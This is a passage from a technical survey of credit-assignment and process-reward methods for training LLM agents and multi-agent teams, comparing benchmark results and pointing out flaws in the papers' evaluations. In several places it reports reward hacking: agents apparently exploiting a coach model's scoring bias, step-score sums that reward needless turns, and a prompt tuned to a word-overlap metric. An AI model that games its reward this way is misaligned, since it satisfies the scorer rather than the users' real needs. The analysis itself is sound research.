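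In each round, Optimas picks a component at random and improves it using only its local reward. For a prompt, it tries several candidates and takes the one with the highest average score. It trains model weights with PPO, and for a setting such as the number of passages, it favors values with higher scores. As a safeguard, it then runs the changed system on 20 validation inputs and keeps the change only if the global reward rises.

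After each accepted change, Optimas collects a small batch of new preference pairs and updates the reward functions on these and some older pairs. Without these updates, the reward functions would become outdated, as old ratings of plans and reflections do. A change to the question rewriter also gives every later component unfamiliar inputs.

### Results on five systems

The next table gives the results for the five test systems. TextGrad revises prompts using a language model's written criticism, and DSPy searches for better instructions. The first two tasks are scored by accuracy, retrieval by how near the top the right item appears, HotpotQA by word overlap with the reference answer, and coding by the share of programs that pass their tests.

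| Task | Components | Test cases | Unoptimized | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon product recommendation | 3 | 99 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| PubMedQA medical questions | 4 | 500 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| STaRK-Prime biomedical retrieval | 3 | 96 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 100 | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| BigCodeBench coding | 3 | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

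Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. DSPy lowered performance on two, and TextGrad lowered it on four, though only its drop on HotpotQA was large. Another baseline, which trains components to imitate outputs from successful runs, lowered the HotpotQA score to 21.2.

Wu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but on two tasks they did not compare Optimas with the highest-scoring alternative. The 14.3% gain on Amazon is relative to the unoptimized system, even though a reinforcement learning baseline scored higher, at 21.9. The 9.0% gain on coding is relative to TextGrad, which scored lower than the unoptimized system. The average improvement over the highest-scoring alternative on each task is 10.6%.

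The comparison also favors Optimas in some ways. On Amazon, TextGrad and DSPy changed only the last component's prompt, while Optimas could also train the models in the other two. Wu and colleagues turned off DSPy's search for worked examples to put in the prompt. On PubMedQA, a method that only chooses which language model each component uses reached 67.9, so most of the gain there probably comes from better model choices.

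Results can vary widely between optimization runs. In a separate HotpotQA experiment, Wu and colleagues tried 3, 5, 7 and 10 candidate prompts per step and got final scores of 28.2, 19.5, 29.7 and 24.1. The number of candidates is unlikely to have such an irregular effect, so chance probably explains much of the spread.

A local reward also inherits the biases of the final reward. On HotpotQA, the answer generator's reward function scored short answers higher, and the optimized prompt limited answer length. This suits a word-overlap score, which penalizes extra words, but users might have wanted an explanation.

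### A stable combination that is not the best one

Wu and colleagues prove that Optimas converges to a component-wise maximum, provided that each round finds the best setting for its component and this setting is unique. If $\ell(v)$ is the average final reward with settings $v$, the final settings $v^*$ satisfy

$$\ell(v^*) \ge \ell(v_k, v^*_{-k})$$

for every component $k$ and every alternative setting $v_k$, where $v^*_{-k}$ are the final settings of all the other components. No change to a single component can then improve the system, but changing two at once might.

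Suppose a planner can write either plain sentences (A) or structured commands (B), and the executor's prompt can specify either format. The table shows the average final reward.

| | Executor expects A | Executor expects B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner writes A | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Planner writes B | 0.2 | 0.9 |

If both components start with A, switching only one to B lowers the reward from 0.6 to 0.2, and only switching both together raises it to 0.9. Perfectly aligned local rewards would favor A for both components, and the validation check would reject any single switch to B. Making the reward functions more accurate wouldn't help, because they would already measure the effect of a single change correctly.

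The outcome depends on where the system starts. If the executor expects B with probability $q$, the planner earns $0.6 - 0.4q$ by writing A and $0.2 + 0.7q$ by writing B, so writing B earns more once $q$ exceeds 4/11 (about 36%). A planner that learns while the executor still varies may therefore find the better combination, but one that learns after the executor has settled on A will not.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since five components with four options each have 1,024 possible combinations. It is more realistic to start from several configurations and test joint changes only where two components share a format or other convention.

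### A coach that scores every action

Optimas has to rerun part of the system to make its preference pairs. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) describes MAPPA, a method for training teams of agents without such reruns. A general-purpose language model, called the coach, scores every action from 0 to 10. It reads the input that the agent received, the action and any tool output, including error messages. Unlike the single-agent judges described earlier, it also considers the agent's role in the team. Each agent has its own weights and trains on its own scores. If the correct result is known, the coach sees it only when scoring the last agent's last action.

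In one experiment, a data engineer prepares files, a modeler trains a predictor and an analyst produces the final predictions. If the analyst's code crashes because a file is missing, the coach can check which files the earlier agents saved and give the data engineer a low score for the omission. But the coach's instructions also assign a score of 2 or 3 to code that crashed because of an upstream failure, so the analyst can still lose reward for another agent's mistake.

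The other experiment uses a problem solver, a code executor and a verifier on two mathematics competitions, AMC and the harder AIME.

| Test | Parameters per agent | Before training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, 32 problems | 1.5 billion | 60.9% | 78.1% |
| AMC, 32 problems | 4 billion | 78.1% | 85.9% |
| AIME, 30 problems | 1.5 billion | 24.2% | 29.2% |
| AIME, 30 problems | 4 billion | 49.2% | 66.7% |
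| Data analysis, 6 tasks | 4 billion | 50.0% | 66.7% |

These gains are encouraging, but they come from single training runs, and Li and colleagues chose the best checkpoint using the test problems. They also compared the trained teams only with untrained ones, not with a team trained on the final reward alone, so the experiments can't show how much the coach's scores contributed. The gain in data analysis is four of 24 attempts, and half of it disappeared with further training.

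That later decline affected only the tasks that involved predicting categories, where success rose from 43.8% to 56.2% and then fell back to 43.8%. Success at predicting numbers rose from 62.5% to 87.5% and stayed there. The coach consistently gave higher scores on the number tasks, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to exploit this bias. MAPPA's training method may have made the problem worse, because it normalizes scores across the whole batch instead of within each task, so ordinary work on a generously scored task can look better than average. It also adds up the scores of an agent's later actions. These scores are never negative, so their sum can reward needless turns, as summed promise scores can.

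### Replacing one message and rerunning the rest

Li and colleagues normalize across the batch because GRPO compares attempts that start from the same state, and in a team each run gives the later agents a different input. C3, from Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, creates suitable groups by resampling one message at a time. It returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples several alternatives from the same context and lets the rest of the team finish the task from each one. With $n$ alternatives and equal numbers of continuations, the credit for message $a_j$ in context $h$ is

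$$\hat{A}_j = \hat{Q}(h, a_j) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \ne j} \hat{Q}(h, a_k)$$

where $\hat{Q}$ is the average final reward over a message's continuations.

In the main experiment, a reasoner writes two plans for a mathematics problem and an actor writes four solutions from each. Suppose three solutions from the first plan are correct and one from the second. The plans then get credits of +0.50 and −0.50. C3 compares each solution only with the others from the same plan, and the table shows the credit each solution gets.

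| Plan | Correct solutions | Credit for the plan | Credit for a correct solution | Credit for a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 of 4 | +0.50 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| Second | 1 of 4 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −0.33 |

The executor loses more reward for failing with a good plan than for failing with a bad one, which reduces how much it is penalized for the planner's mistakes.

The estimate is unbiased if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues' agent teams meet this condition because each agent reads only recorded text. The estimate may be biased if a tool changes something that nobody can restore.

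With a 4-billion-parameter model and a limit of 512 tokens per message, C3 solved 82.8% of a 500-problem mathematics test, averaged over five training runs. A method that gives every message in an attempt the same credit solved 74.5%, and one that uses a learned value model solved 69.3%. The gain was much smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens, where the untrained team already solved 88.5% and C3 raised this to only 89.5%. Much of the advantage at 512 tokens may therefore have come from learning to write concisely.

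Chen and colleagues also tested the credit estimates directly. They ranked alternative plans by running 16 new continuations from each, and used this ranking as a reference. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such reference rankings. A value model trained on the same kind of data had a correlation of 0.29.

This accuracy doesn't hold for long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations from the first agent's messages in half and compared the message rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three and 0.01 for ten. The first agent in the ten-agent chain only restates the problem, so its wording hardly affects the result. Given the variances they measured, matching the two-agent reliability would take more than 100 continuations per message in each half, instead of two.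 In such cases it makes more sense to leave the first agent unchanged.

### Sharing credit among components

A different way to assign credit is to ask what the system would achieve without a component. The answer depends on which other components are present. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages over all the possibilities:

$$\phi_m = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{m\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{m\}) - v(S)\big)$$

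Here $N$ is the set of all components and $v(S)$ is the reward when only the components in $S$ take part. An equivalent method is to add the components in every possible order and average how much each one raises the reward when it joins.

Suppose a system has a planner and two searchers, and succeeds if the planner and at least one searcher are present. The components can join in six possible orders. In the two that begin with the planner, the first searcher to join turns failure into success, so each searcher gets full credit once. In the other four, a searcher is already there when the planner joins, so the planner gets full credit. The Shapley values are therefore 4/6 for the planner and 1/6 for each searcher, which add up to the reward of 1.

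*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP and describes its credit as Shapley-based, but the method uses a simpler calculation. After each attempt, SHARP masks one worker's contribution, lets the system finish without it and measures the change in the final reward. The planner gets a share of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. The next table applies these rules to the example.

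| Component | Shapley value | Drop in reward if removed | SHARP's marginal credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| First searcher | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| Second searcher | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either searcher changes nothing because the other can replace it, so neither the searchers nor the planner get marginal credit. All three still receive SHARP's shared reward for a correct answer. This case may be common. After training with SHARP, 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4% had negative credit, leaving about 83% with none. Some of those calls were probably useless, but others may have done useful work that another call duplicated.

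With an 8-billion-parameter model, SHARP averaged 32.6% over four sets of search questions, compared with 30.8% for MATPO, which trains a similar planner and workers on the shared reward alone. The largest gain was on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. SHARP scored 50.8% there, and MATPO scored 47.0%. Crediting only the planner gave 47.6%, and crediting only the workers gave 48.0%. The MuSiQue test had 200 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. SHARP led on all four sets, which is some evidence of a real effect, but its lead on one was only 0.2 points.

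Chen and colleagues show that removing an agent's message measures the value of having the agent there at all, while C3, which replaces the message, measures whether it was better than others the agent might have written. At any one point in a run, both measures rank the agent's possible messages in the same order, but they differ by an offset that varies from point to point and that more reruns don't remove. Credits based on removal are therefore less reliable for comparing different agents.

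Reruns can't correct a faulty outcome reward either. In one of SHARP's examples, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that no formal parties existed yet. Without this report, the planner leaned toward the Democratic-Republicans, a party founded later. SHARP counted the worker as harmful, evidently because the answer key listed a party.

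### Extra runs and misplaced blame

The methods differ greatly in how many extra runs they need. The next table assumes a planner and four workers that each write one message, with eight attempts at a task.

| Method | Extra work for the task |
|---|---|
| MAPPA | 40 coach calls and no reruns |
| Optimas, once its reward functions are trained | No reruns |
| SHARP | 32 partial reruns |
| Exact Shapley values | About 240 reruns |
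| C3, with four alternatives and four continuations for each message | 80 partial runs, in place of the eight attempts |

Optimas needs most of its runs in advance. For the Amazon system, Wu and colleagues count about 313 full runs, with 120 to train the reward functions, 100 to update them and 93 for validation. The count appears to cover the preference pairs for only one of the three components, so the real total may be about twice as high. It also includes only one run per candidate output, which makes each label noisy.

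SHARP's reruns nearly doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. C3 can save compute in a small team because it reuses the messages before the one it is testing. Its two plans and eight solutions take 10 messages, while eight separate attempts take 16. Training used 37% fewer tokens than the method with a learned value model, and 32% fewer with three agents. Both comparisons gave C3 the same number of runs per problem as the other methods. If each message instead gets its own four alternatives, as in the table, longer chains need more runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists compute as C3's main limitation, because the amount needed grows with the number of messages and the length of the run. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes comparisons that use less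 compute and often need little or no additional text from the agents.

A judge avoids these drawbacks but has to guess what would have happened otherwise. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a judge reads the log of a failed run and names the earliest decisive mistake and the agent responsible, without testing whether a correction would have changed the result. This can work well when a mistake leaves a clear trace, such as a missing file, but it is less reliable when an output's effect depends on what later components do with it. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o 20 examples and asked it to score component outputs. Its scores agreed with the outputs' effects on the final reward in 49.5% of pairs, no better than chance, compared with 78.0% for the trained local rewards.

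In the earlier example of the planner and executor, a reasonable judgment can lead to the wrong fix. Suppose the planner writes plain sentences, the executor expects structured commands, and the system earns a reward of 0.2. A judge might blame the executor for failing to follow a clear plan. Changing the executor raises the reward to 0.6, but changing the planner would have raised it to 0.9. Neither component is at fault by itself, and the only way to find the better change is to test both.

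Zhang proves that text logs can leave even the sign of a component's credit unknown. Suppose a retriever refreshes its index in half of all runs, depending on a condition that the log doesn't record, and every run succeeds. If the runs with a refresh would have failed without it, and the others would have succeeded either way, the refresh is worth +0.5 on average. If instead a refresh would have made the runs without one fail, and made no difference to the rest, it is worth −0.5. The logs are identical in both cases, so no judge could use them to tell which is true.

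When developers can restore the state of a run, they can check a judge by replaying a sample of the steps it marks as faulty. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a replay tool that resamples a step from the same policy, reruns what follows and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. If resampling the faulted steps rarely improves the outcome, or improves it no more than resampling steps the judge marked as sound, the judge's scores are too unreliable for training the components.

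## Fine-tuning an agent with step scores

Scores for steps and components improve an agent only when a training algorithm uses them. Developers must decide how far the agent may change before they retrain the reward model, and how to combine the step scores with the outcome reward, which remains the goal. They can also compare steps across the agent's own attempts instead of using a reward model.

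### Training the agent and the reward model in turn

Choudhury's AgentPRM first trains a reward model on the agent's attempts and then updates the agent. In round $i$, the new policy is

$$\pi_i = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{i-1}\big)$$

The states $s$ come from recorded attempts, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the previous one, which produced the reward model's training data. The optimal policy multiplies each action's old probability by $e^{Q/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, the agent with the cold mug initially goes to the microwave with probability 2/3 ($Q = 0.75$) and to the cabinet with probability 1/3 ($Q = 0.45$). The probability of the microwave rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and to about 98% with $\beta = 0.1$.

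In practice, Choudhury uses online DPO. The agent writes two responses in a recorded state, the reward model scores both, and DPO makes the higher-scoring response more likely. This stage never runs the environment, so ordinary software for training on single responses can handle it. It also avoids the incentive for long attempts that adding up promise scores creates, because it compares each response only with another from the same state. However, the agent meets no new situations until the next round, when it makes new attempts and a new reward model is trained on them.

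| Agent, 3 billion parameters | Success on unseen ALFWorld tasks | Average number of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9% | 14.9 |
| After one round | 73.9% | 14.0 |
| After two rounds | 85.8% | 12.6 |
| After three rounds | 88.1% | 12.7 |

The agent completed 16 more of the 134 tasks after the second round, compared with 12 more after the first and three more after the third. Most of the second round's gain came in the first 150 updates, while the first round's gain came later. Choudhury suggests that the second reward model was a better guide because it had learned from more successful attempts. The final agent did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, which completed 76.1% of the tasks with the same prompt and no training.

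These results show that the loop works, but not that step scores are necessary, because the paper compares the agent with prompted models and imitation, not with an agent trained on the outcome reward alone. The number of attempts used is also unclear, because the paper gives both 10,000 and 70,000 for the same success rates.

### Better starting states and better proposals

The first round was slow partly because the reward model can only choose among responses the agent proposes. Choudhury tried two remedies with the same starting agent and reward model.

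One remedy was to take half of the states from the agent's own attempts and half from those of an expert that completes 91% of the tasks. Peak success rose from 73.9% to 82%. In reinforcement learning, this is called changing the reset distribution, but here the environment didn't need to be reset because the agent only had to read part of an expert's attempt and write the next action. The reward model's scores on the expert's states were apparently good enough to help, even though it had never trained on those states.

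The other remedy changed the proposals. While generating responses, the agent received an extra instruction to form a hypothesis, for example about where an object might be, and to explore possible strategies. Training then used the original prompt without this instruction. Peak success rose to 84% without an expert. The difference between 82% and 84% is about three tasks, so the experiment doesn't show which remedy is better, but the extra instruction is very easy to try.

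The reference policy discussed earlier helps by making the scores less noisy. Imitating that policy before reinforcement learning was not enough to keep training stable.

### Three ways to combine step scores with the outcome

In AgentPRM, the outcome reward affects the agent only through the reward model's labels. Most other methods also use the outcome reward directly in the update, which limits the damage a wrong step score can do.

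The simplest method is to add the two. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, follow an earlier method called RLAnything in giving step $t$ the reward

$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where $o$ is the outcome reward and each $r_i$ is one of $m$ votes by a judge model that has seen the action and its result. A vote is +1, 0 or −1. To turn these rewards into advantages, they compare steps that have the same position in different attempts, so the third step of one attempt competes with the third steps of the others. They chose position because agents working in a command-line terminal rarely return to the same state.

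Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, shift both rewards before adding them. In their method, PPR, a reward model with 8 billion parameters gives each search step a score $\hat{r}_t$ between 0 and 1, using written principles such as relevance and consistency. The step's reward is then

$$r_t = \hat{r}_t + o - 1$$

Each step of a failed attempt therefore gets a reward between −1 and 0, and each step of a successful one between 0 and 1. The final answer gets the outcome reward, and PPO uses a learned value function to turn the rewards into advantages.

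The third method relies on step scores least. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect answers. It uses a process reward model only when every attempt fails, because GRPO would then provide no learning signal. In that case, it gives each step the sum of its own score and all later scores in the attempt, and normalizes these sums across all steps in the group.

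Suppose four attempts at the mug task each have two scored steps. The agent takes either the mug or a plate, and then either heats what it holds or doesn't. Good steps score 1, and bad steps score 0 (−1 under OpenClaw-RL). Only the attempt with two good steps succeeds. The table shows the advantages of the first and second steps, except for PPR, where it shows the rewards that PPO receives.

| Attempt | GRPO and VeriGate | OpenClaw-RL | PPR (rewards) |
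|---|---|---|---|
| Takes mug, heats it | +1.73, +1.73 | +1.35, +1.35 | +1, +1 |
| Takes mug, doesn't heat it | −0.58, −0.58 | +0.58, −0.96 | 0, −1 |
| Takes plate, heats it | −0.58, −0.58 | −0.96, +0.58 | −1, 0 |
| Takes plate, doesn't heat it | −0.58, −0.58 | −0.96, −0.96 | −1, −1 |

OpenClaw-RL rewards taking the mug even when the attempt fails. PPR neither penalizes nor rewards that step in a failed attempt, and VeriGate penalizes it, as GRPO does. Now suppose the first attempt also fails because the agent runs out of steps on its way to the cabinet.

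| Attempt | GRPO | OpenClaw-RL | PPR (rewards) | VeriGate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes mug, heats it | 0, 0 | +1, +1 | 0, 0 | +1.89, +0.38 |
| Takes mug, doesn't heat it | 0, 0 | +1, −1 | 0, −1 | +0.38, −1.13 |
| Takes plate, heats it | 0, 0 | −1, +1 | −1, 0 | +0.38, +0.38 |
| Takes plate, doesn't heat it | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −1.13, −1.13 |

In the two middle rows, VeriGate now gives the same advantage to taking the plate as to taking the mug, because the good step after the plate raises the first step's total. Its totals also shrink toward the end of an attempt, since fewer scores remain to be added. First steps in the table have an average advantage of +0.38 and second steps −0.38, although both have the same share of good steps. Comparing steps by position, as OpenClaw-RL does, removes this difference.

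Summing rewards over steps can also cause a problem in PPR, because its formula assumes that the step score and the outcome reward both average 0.5. If an agent's steps average 0.8 and it answers 40% of questions correctly, each extra step adds an average reward of 0.2, which encourages needless searches. This doesn't seem to have happened in Xu and colleagues' training, where the agent searched more at first but settled on a single valid search per question.

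### Agents trained with and without step scores

The fairest test is to train the same model twice, once with the outcome reward alone and once with step scores added. The next table gives the results from OpenClaw-RL and PPR. For PPR, the outcome-only method is Search-R1, which uses the same exact-match reward. The averages cover three sets of questions that usually need one search and four sets that need several.

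| Test | Outcome reward only | With step scores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, competition mathematics with tool calls | 19% | 25% |
| OpenClaw-RL, operating a computer's graphical interface | 31% | 33% |
| PPR, one search, 3 billion parameters | 42.9% | 48.6% |
| PPR, several searches, 3 billion parameters | 25.1% | 29.1% |
| PPR, one search, 7 billion parameters | 46.4% | 51.4% |
| PPR, several searches, 7 billion parameters | 31.0% | 31.6% |

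Step scores helped in every row, but the evidence from OpenClaw-RL is thin. Its mathematics test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a six-point difference is about two problems, and the agent was tested on graphical tasks it had trained on. Wang and colleagues also report that RLAnything consistently beat outcome-only training on graphical interfaces, text games and coding.

PPR's gains are larger, but the larger model gained five points on single-search questions and almost nothing on questions that need several searches, even though step scores should matter most when an attempt has many steps. Two other outcome-only methods, ReSearch and R1-Searcher, averaged about 33% on the questions that need several searches, slightly more than PPR.

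The way that PPR combines the rewards mattered a great deal. On the single-search questions, with the smaller model, using raw step scores without the shift gave 38.4%, which is worse than using no step scores. Adding all the step scores to the final reward gave 44.6%. (The same ablation gives 49.1% for the full method, because it lists a higher score on one dataset than the main results do.)

The choice of reward model mattered just as much. When Xu and colleagues replaced their trained reward model with each of three general-purpose models, one with 235 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 33% to 35% over all seven sets, below Search-R1's 37.6%. The trained reward model judged steps only slightly more accurately than the model it was trained from (61.3% compared with 59.0%), but it almost always returned a score in the required format. Two of the general-purpose models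 did so only 70% to 90% of the time. A missing score can turn into a low reward for a good step, so some of the difference in training may have come from formatting rather than judgment.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* reports that its data analysis agent, trained with step scores, reached 78.73% on DABench. This is the gain over outcome-only training described earlier, though the paper shows the outcome-only agent's accuracy only in a chart. The reward is half the outcome and half the average step score, and GRPO gives the same advantage to every token in an attempt. The step scores can therefore only separate better attempts from worse ones, not teach the agent which steps were good. This is useful when all four attempts in a group fail and so have the same outcome reward, which happens in 41% of groups for an agent that succeeds 20% of the time. The agent trained with process rewards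 also became more likely to solve a problem at least once in three tries, while the outcome-only agent did not.

The reward model in that experiment has 4 billion parameters and checks each step by running code. It took 24.7 seconds per sample, or 3.3 seconds when many checks ran in parallel. Without parallel checks, scoring could easily take longer than generating the attempts.

Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent with PPO on BabyAI and TextCraft, using only their reward model's score for the last step as the reward for the whole attempt. Training was steadier and results were better than with two other learned reward models. However, the label for the last step is the outcome reward, so their model was acting as an outcome reward model, and the experiment doesn't test training on scores for each step. It also didn't include an agent trained on the true outcome reward,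 which both environments provide.

Researchers at Alibaba, Ant Group and Tencent co-wrote several of the papers in this section. They trained open models with at most 8 billion parameters on public benchmarks, so their results are not evidence of how those companies train their own products.

### How much comes from crediting individual steps

VeriGate's ablations separate the effect of scoring failed attempts from the effect of scoring individual steps. The tasks are math problems, so the steps are lines of reasoning, not actions in an environment. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter model's unweighted average accuracy on six tests.

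| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version with outcome rewards only | 26.6% |
| One combined step score per attempt, in every group | 10.0% |
| One combined step score per attempt, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| Separate step scores, in every group | 21.7% |
| Separate step scores, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the reward model to groups where every attempt fails matters far more than giving each step its own score, which adds only about one point once the restriction is in place. The version that left later scores out of the sums reached 25.3%, so crediting steps for what follows them may also help. However, Dr. GRPO's result shows that a change unrelated to step scores can have an effect of similar size.

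Agrawal and colleagues report an improvement over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter model. These figures are averages of relative gains, so small tests have a lot of influence. For the larger model, one more correct answer out of 30 on AIME counts as a 50% improvement. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6.

### Hints instead of scores

A step's result often shows what the agent should have done, which a single number can't express. An error message may name the missing file, or a user may reply that the agent should have checked the file first. Wang and colleagues therefore have the judge write a short hint whenever the result contains a correction. They add the hint to the agent's prompt and measure how this changes the probability of each token. Training then shifts the agent's token probabilities without the hint toward those with the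 hint.

In a test with simulated users who had fixed preferences, such as a teacher who wants warm comments, an agent trained on both scores and hints learned the preferences after about 10 sessions on average, compared with 14 for scores alone and 30 for hints alone. Hints carry more information than scores but are rarer, because many results contain no correction. Combining scores and hints also beat both the outcome reward alone and the sum of outcome and step rewards when agents used tools to solve mathematics problems.

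Hints can change some token probabilities enormously, which makes training unstable. Wang and colleagues limit the size of each change and choose the hint that changes the agent's likely tokens the least. Without the limit, half of the responses in the tool-use experiment eventually grew so long that the system cut them off, compared with a fifth with the limit.

### Comparing steps taken from the same state

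GiGPO, by Feng and colleagues, compares actions taken from the same environment state and needs no judge or reward model. Like iStar, it adds a weighted step advantage, $A^S$, to GRPO's usual advantage, but it calculates $A^S$ from the returns that followed each action in that state.

Suppose three attempts reach the shelf with the mug in hand. Two go to the microwave and succeed four and eight steps later, and the third goes to the cabinet and fails. With a discount factor of 0.95, the returns are 0.81, 0.66 and 0, and normalizing them gives $A^S$ values of +0.91, +0.48 and −1.39. The calculation uses only attempts that GRPO would have made anyway. If only one attempt reaches a state, there is nothing to compare it with, so $A^S$ is zero. With two or three visits, the comparison is noisy, so Li, Zhou and colleagues pull estimates based on few visits toward the average for the state.

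Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid the need for recurring states. Their method, HCAPO, tells the agent's own model how a successful attempt ended and measures how probable each recorded action then seems. If $p_t$ is the average probability per token of the action at step $t$, and $\bar{p}$ is the mean of $p_t$ over the attempt, the step's estimated value is

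$$Q^H_t = \frac{p_t}{\bar{p}}\,\gamma^{T-t} R$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward. (The average is geometric, and HCAPO limits the ratio to a fixed range.) In an attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the ratios are 1.29, 1.29 and 0.43, so the third step gets much less credit. HCAPO normalizes these values and adds them to the GRPO advantage, ignoring any that would lower the advantage of a step in a successful attempt.

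This takes little compute, about 8% of training time, because the model only reads existing text. On WebShop, successful training also shortened attempts to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO, although the discount in the formula may explain part of the reduction.

HCAPO has two weaknesses that follow from its formula. In a failed attempt with $R = 0$, every $Q^H_t$ is zero, so HCAPO can't identify the mistake that caused the failure, and a group with no successes still provides no training signal. HCAPO also only approximates the ratio in the theory it draws on. The theory divides an action's probability in hindsight by its probability beforehand, while HCAPO divides it by the attempt's average. A routine action that the agent would have taken anyway can therefore get extra credit just for being predictable.

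The next table gives success rates, averaged over three runs. Tan and colleagues took the results for the other methods from earlier papers and used the same settings in their own experiments.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | WebShop, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned value function | 54.4% | 51.5% | 80.4% | 68.7% |
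| GRPO | 72.8% | 56.8% | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 87.0% | 68.5% | 91.4% | 73.8% |

Both methods beat GRPO by 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld and 7 to 12 on WebShop. The differences between the two methods are mostly within the variation between runs. HCAPO reached 96.9% on ALFWorld with the larger model when it used an optional step that spreads credit over neighboring actions.

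### Reward model or state comparison?

Comparing success rates across papers is a poor way to make this choice. In the iStar experiments described earlier, GRPO alone reached 80.1% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter agent, higher than HCAPO's result here. In the same experiments, iStar's learned step scores clearly beat GiGPO only on the puzzle VisualSokoban.

Search questions allow a rougher comparison, because two papers reported similar results for Search-R1. The next table averages scores on six sets of questions and leaves out a seventh, Bamboogle. GiGPO and HCAPO scored more than 30 points above Search-R1 on Bamboogle, a gap so much larger than the others that the test conditions probably differed.

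| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, as tested with PPR | 33.7% | 37.6% |
| PPR | 39.0% | 39.9% |
| Search-R1, as reported with HCAPO | 33.5% | 38.6% |
| GiGPO | 38.4% | 43.6% |
| HCAPO | 40.0% | 43.7% |

With the smaller model, all three methods gained about five to six points over Search-R1. With the larger model, PPR gained 2.3 points and the methods without a reward model gained about five. HCAPO's apparent lead over GiGPO with the larger model comes partly from an arithmetic error. Tan and colleagues report HCAPO's average over all seven sets as 48.3%, but the seven individual results average 47.3%, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO.

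Comparing steps from the same state is worth trying first when states recur often, as in ALFWorld, because it needs no labels, second model or extra attempts. States rarely recur in conversations and terminal sessions, but hindsight credit can still help there if some attempts succeed. Learned step scores have the clearest advantage when states don't recur and most groups contain only failures, since GiGPO and HCAPO then have no success to work backward from.

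## Using step scores to choose actions while the agent runs

Step scores can also improve an agent without changing its weights. The agent proposes several options, a reward model scores them, and the agent follows the one with the highest score. This works even for models that developers can only access through an API and can't train. Methods differ in how much of each option the agent carries out before choosing, which determines what the environment must allow.

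### Four procedures and what they need

Best-of-N over single actions requires the least from the environment. At each step, the agent samples N possible actions, the reward model scores them, and the agent carries out only the one with the highest score. The environment never has to return to an earlier state or run in several copies, so the method works on a live website. However, the reward model has to score each action before its effect is known. Choudhury uses this method with N = 16, and Lin and colleagues use it in QLASS. Web-Shepherd's gain of about 11 points on WebArena-lite came from choosing among five actions.

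In best-of-N over whole attempts, the agent does the task N times and the reward model picks one trajectory. Developers must reset the environment to its starting state between attempts or run N copies, but they never have to restore it to a state partway through an attempt. An outcome reward model is enough because every attempt has finished before scoring starts. Xi and colleagues use their process reward model this way, but select by its score for the last step only. AgentRM also used best-of-N over whole attempts to compare three reward models.

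Step-level beam search keeps N unfinished attempts going at once. In Xi and colleagues' version, each round has four stages:

1. Sample M possible next actions for each of the N attempts.
2. Score all N × M actions.
3. Keep the N actions with the highest scores.
4. Carry these out and read the results.

When two of the chosen actions continue the same attempt, developers have to copy the environment at that point, using the snapshots or replay described earlier.

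Monte Carlo tree search demands the most because it has to return to earlier states many times. Each iteration goes to a state that has scored well or has rarely been visited, tries a new action there, continues the attempt and passes the resulting score back to the steps that led to it. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler best-first search, which always continues from the most promising state found so far. To go back, its search resets the website and replays the actions, because the browser's "back" button can lose text the agent has typed.

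### Emails and purchases

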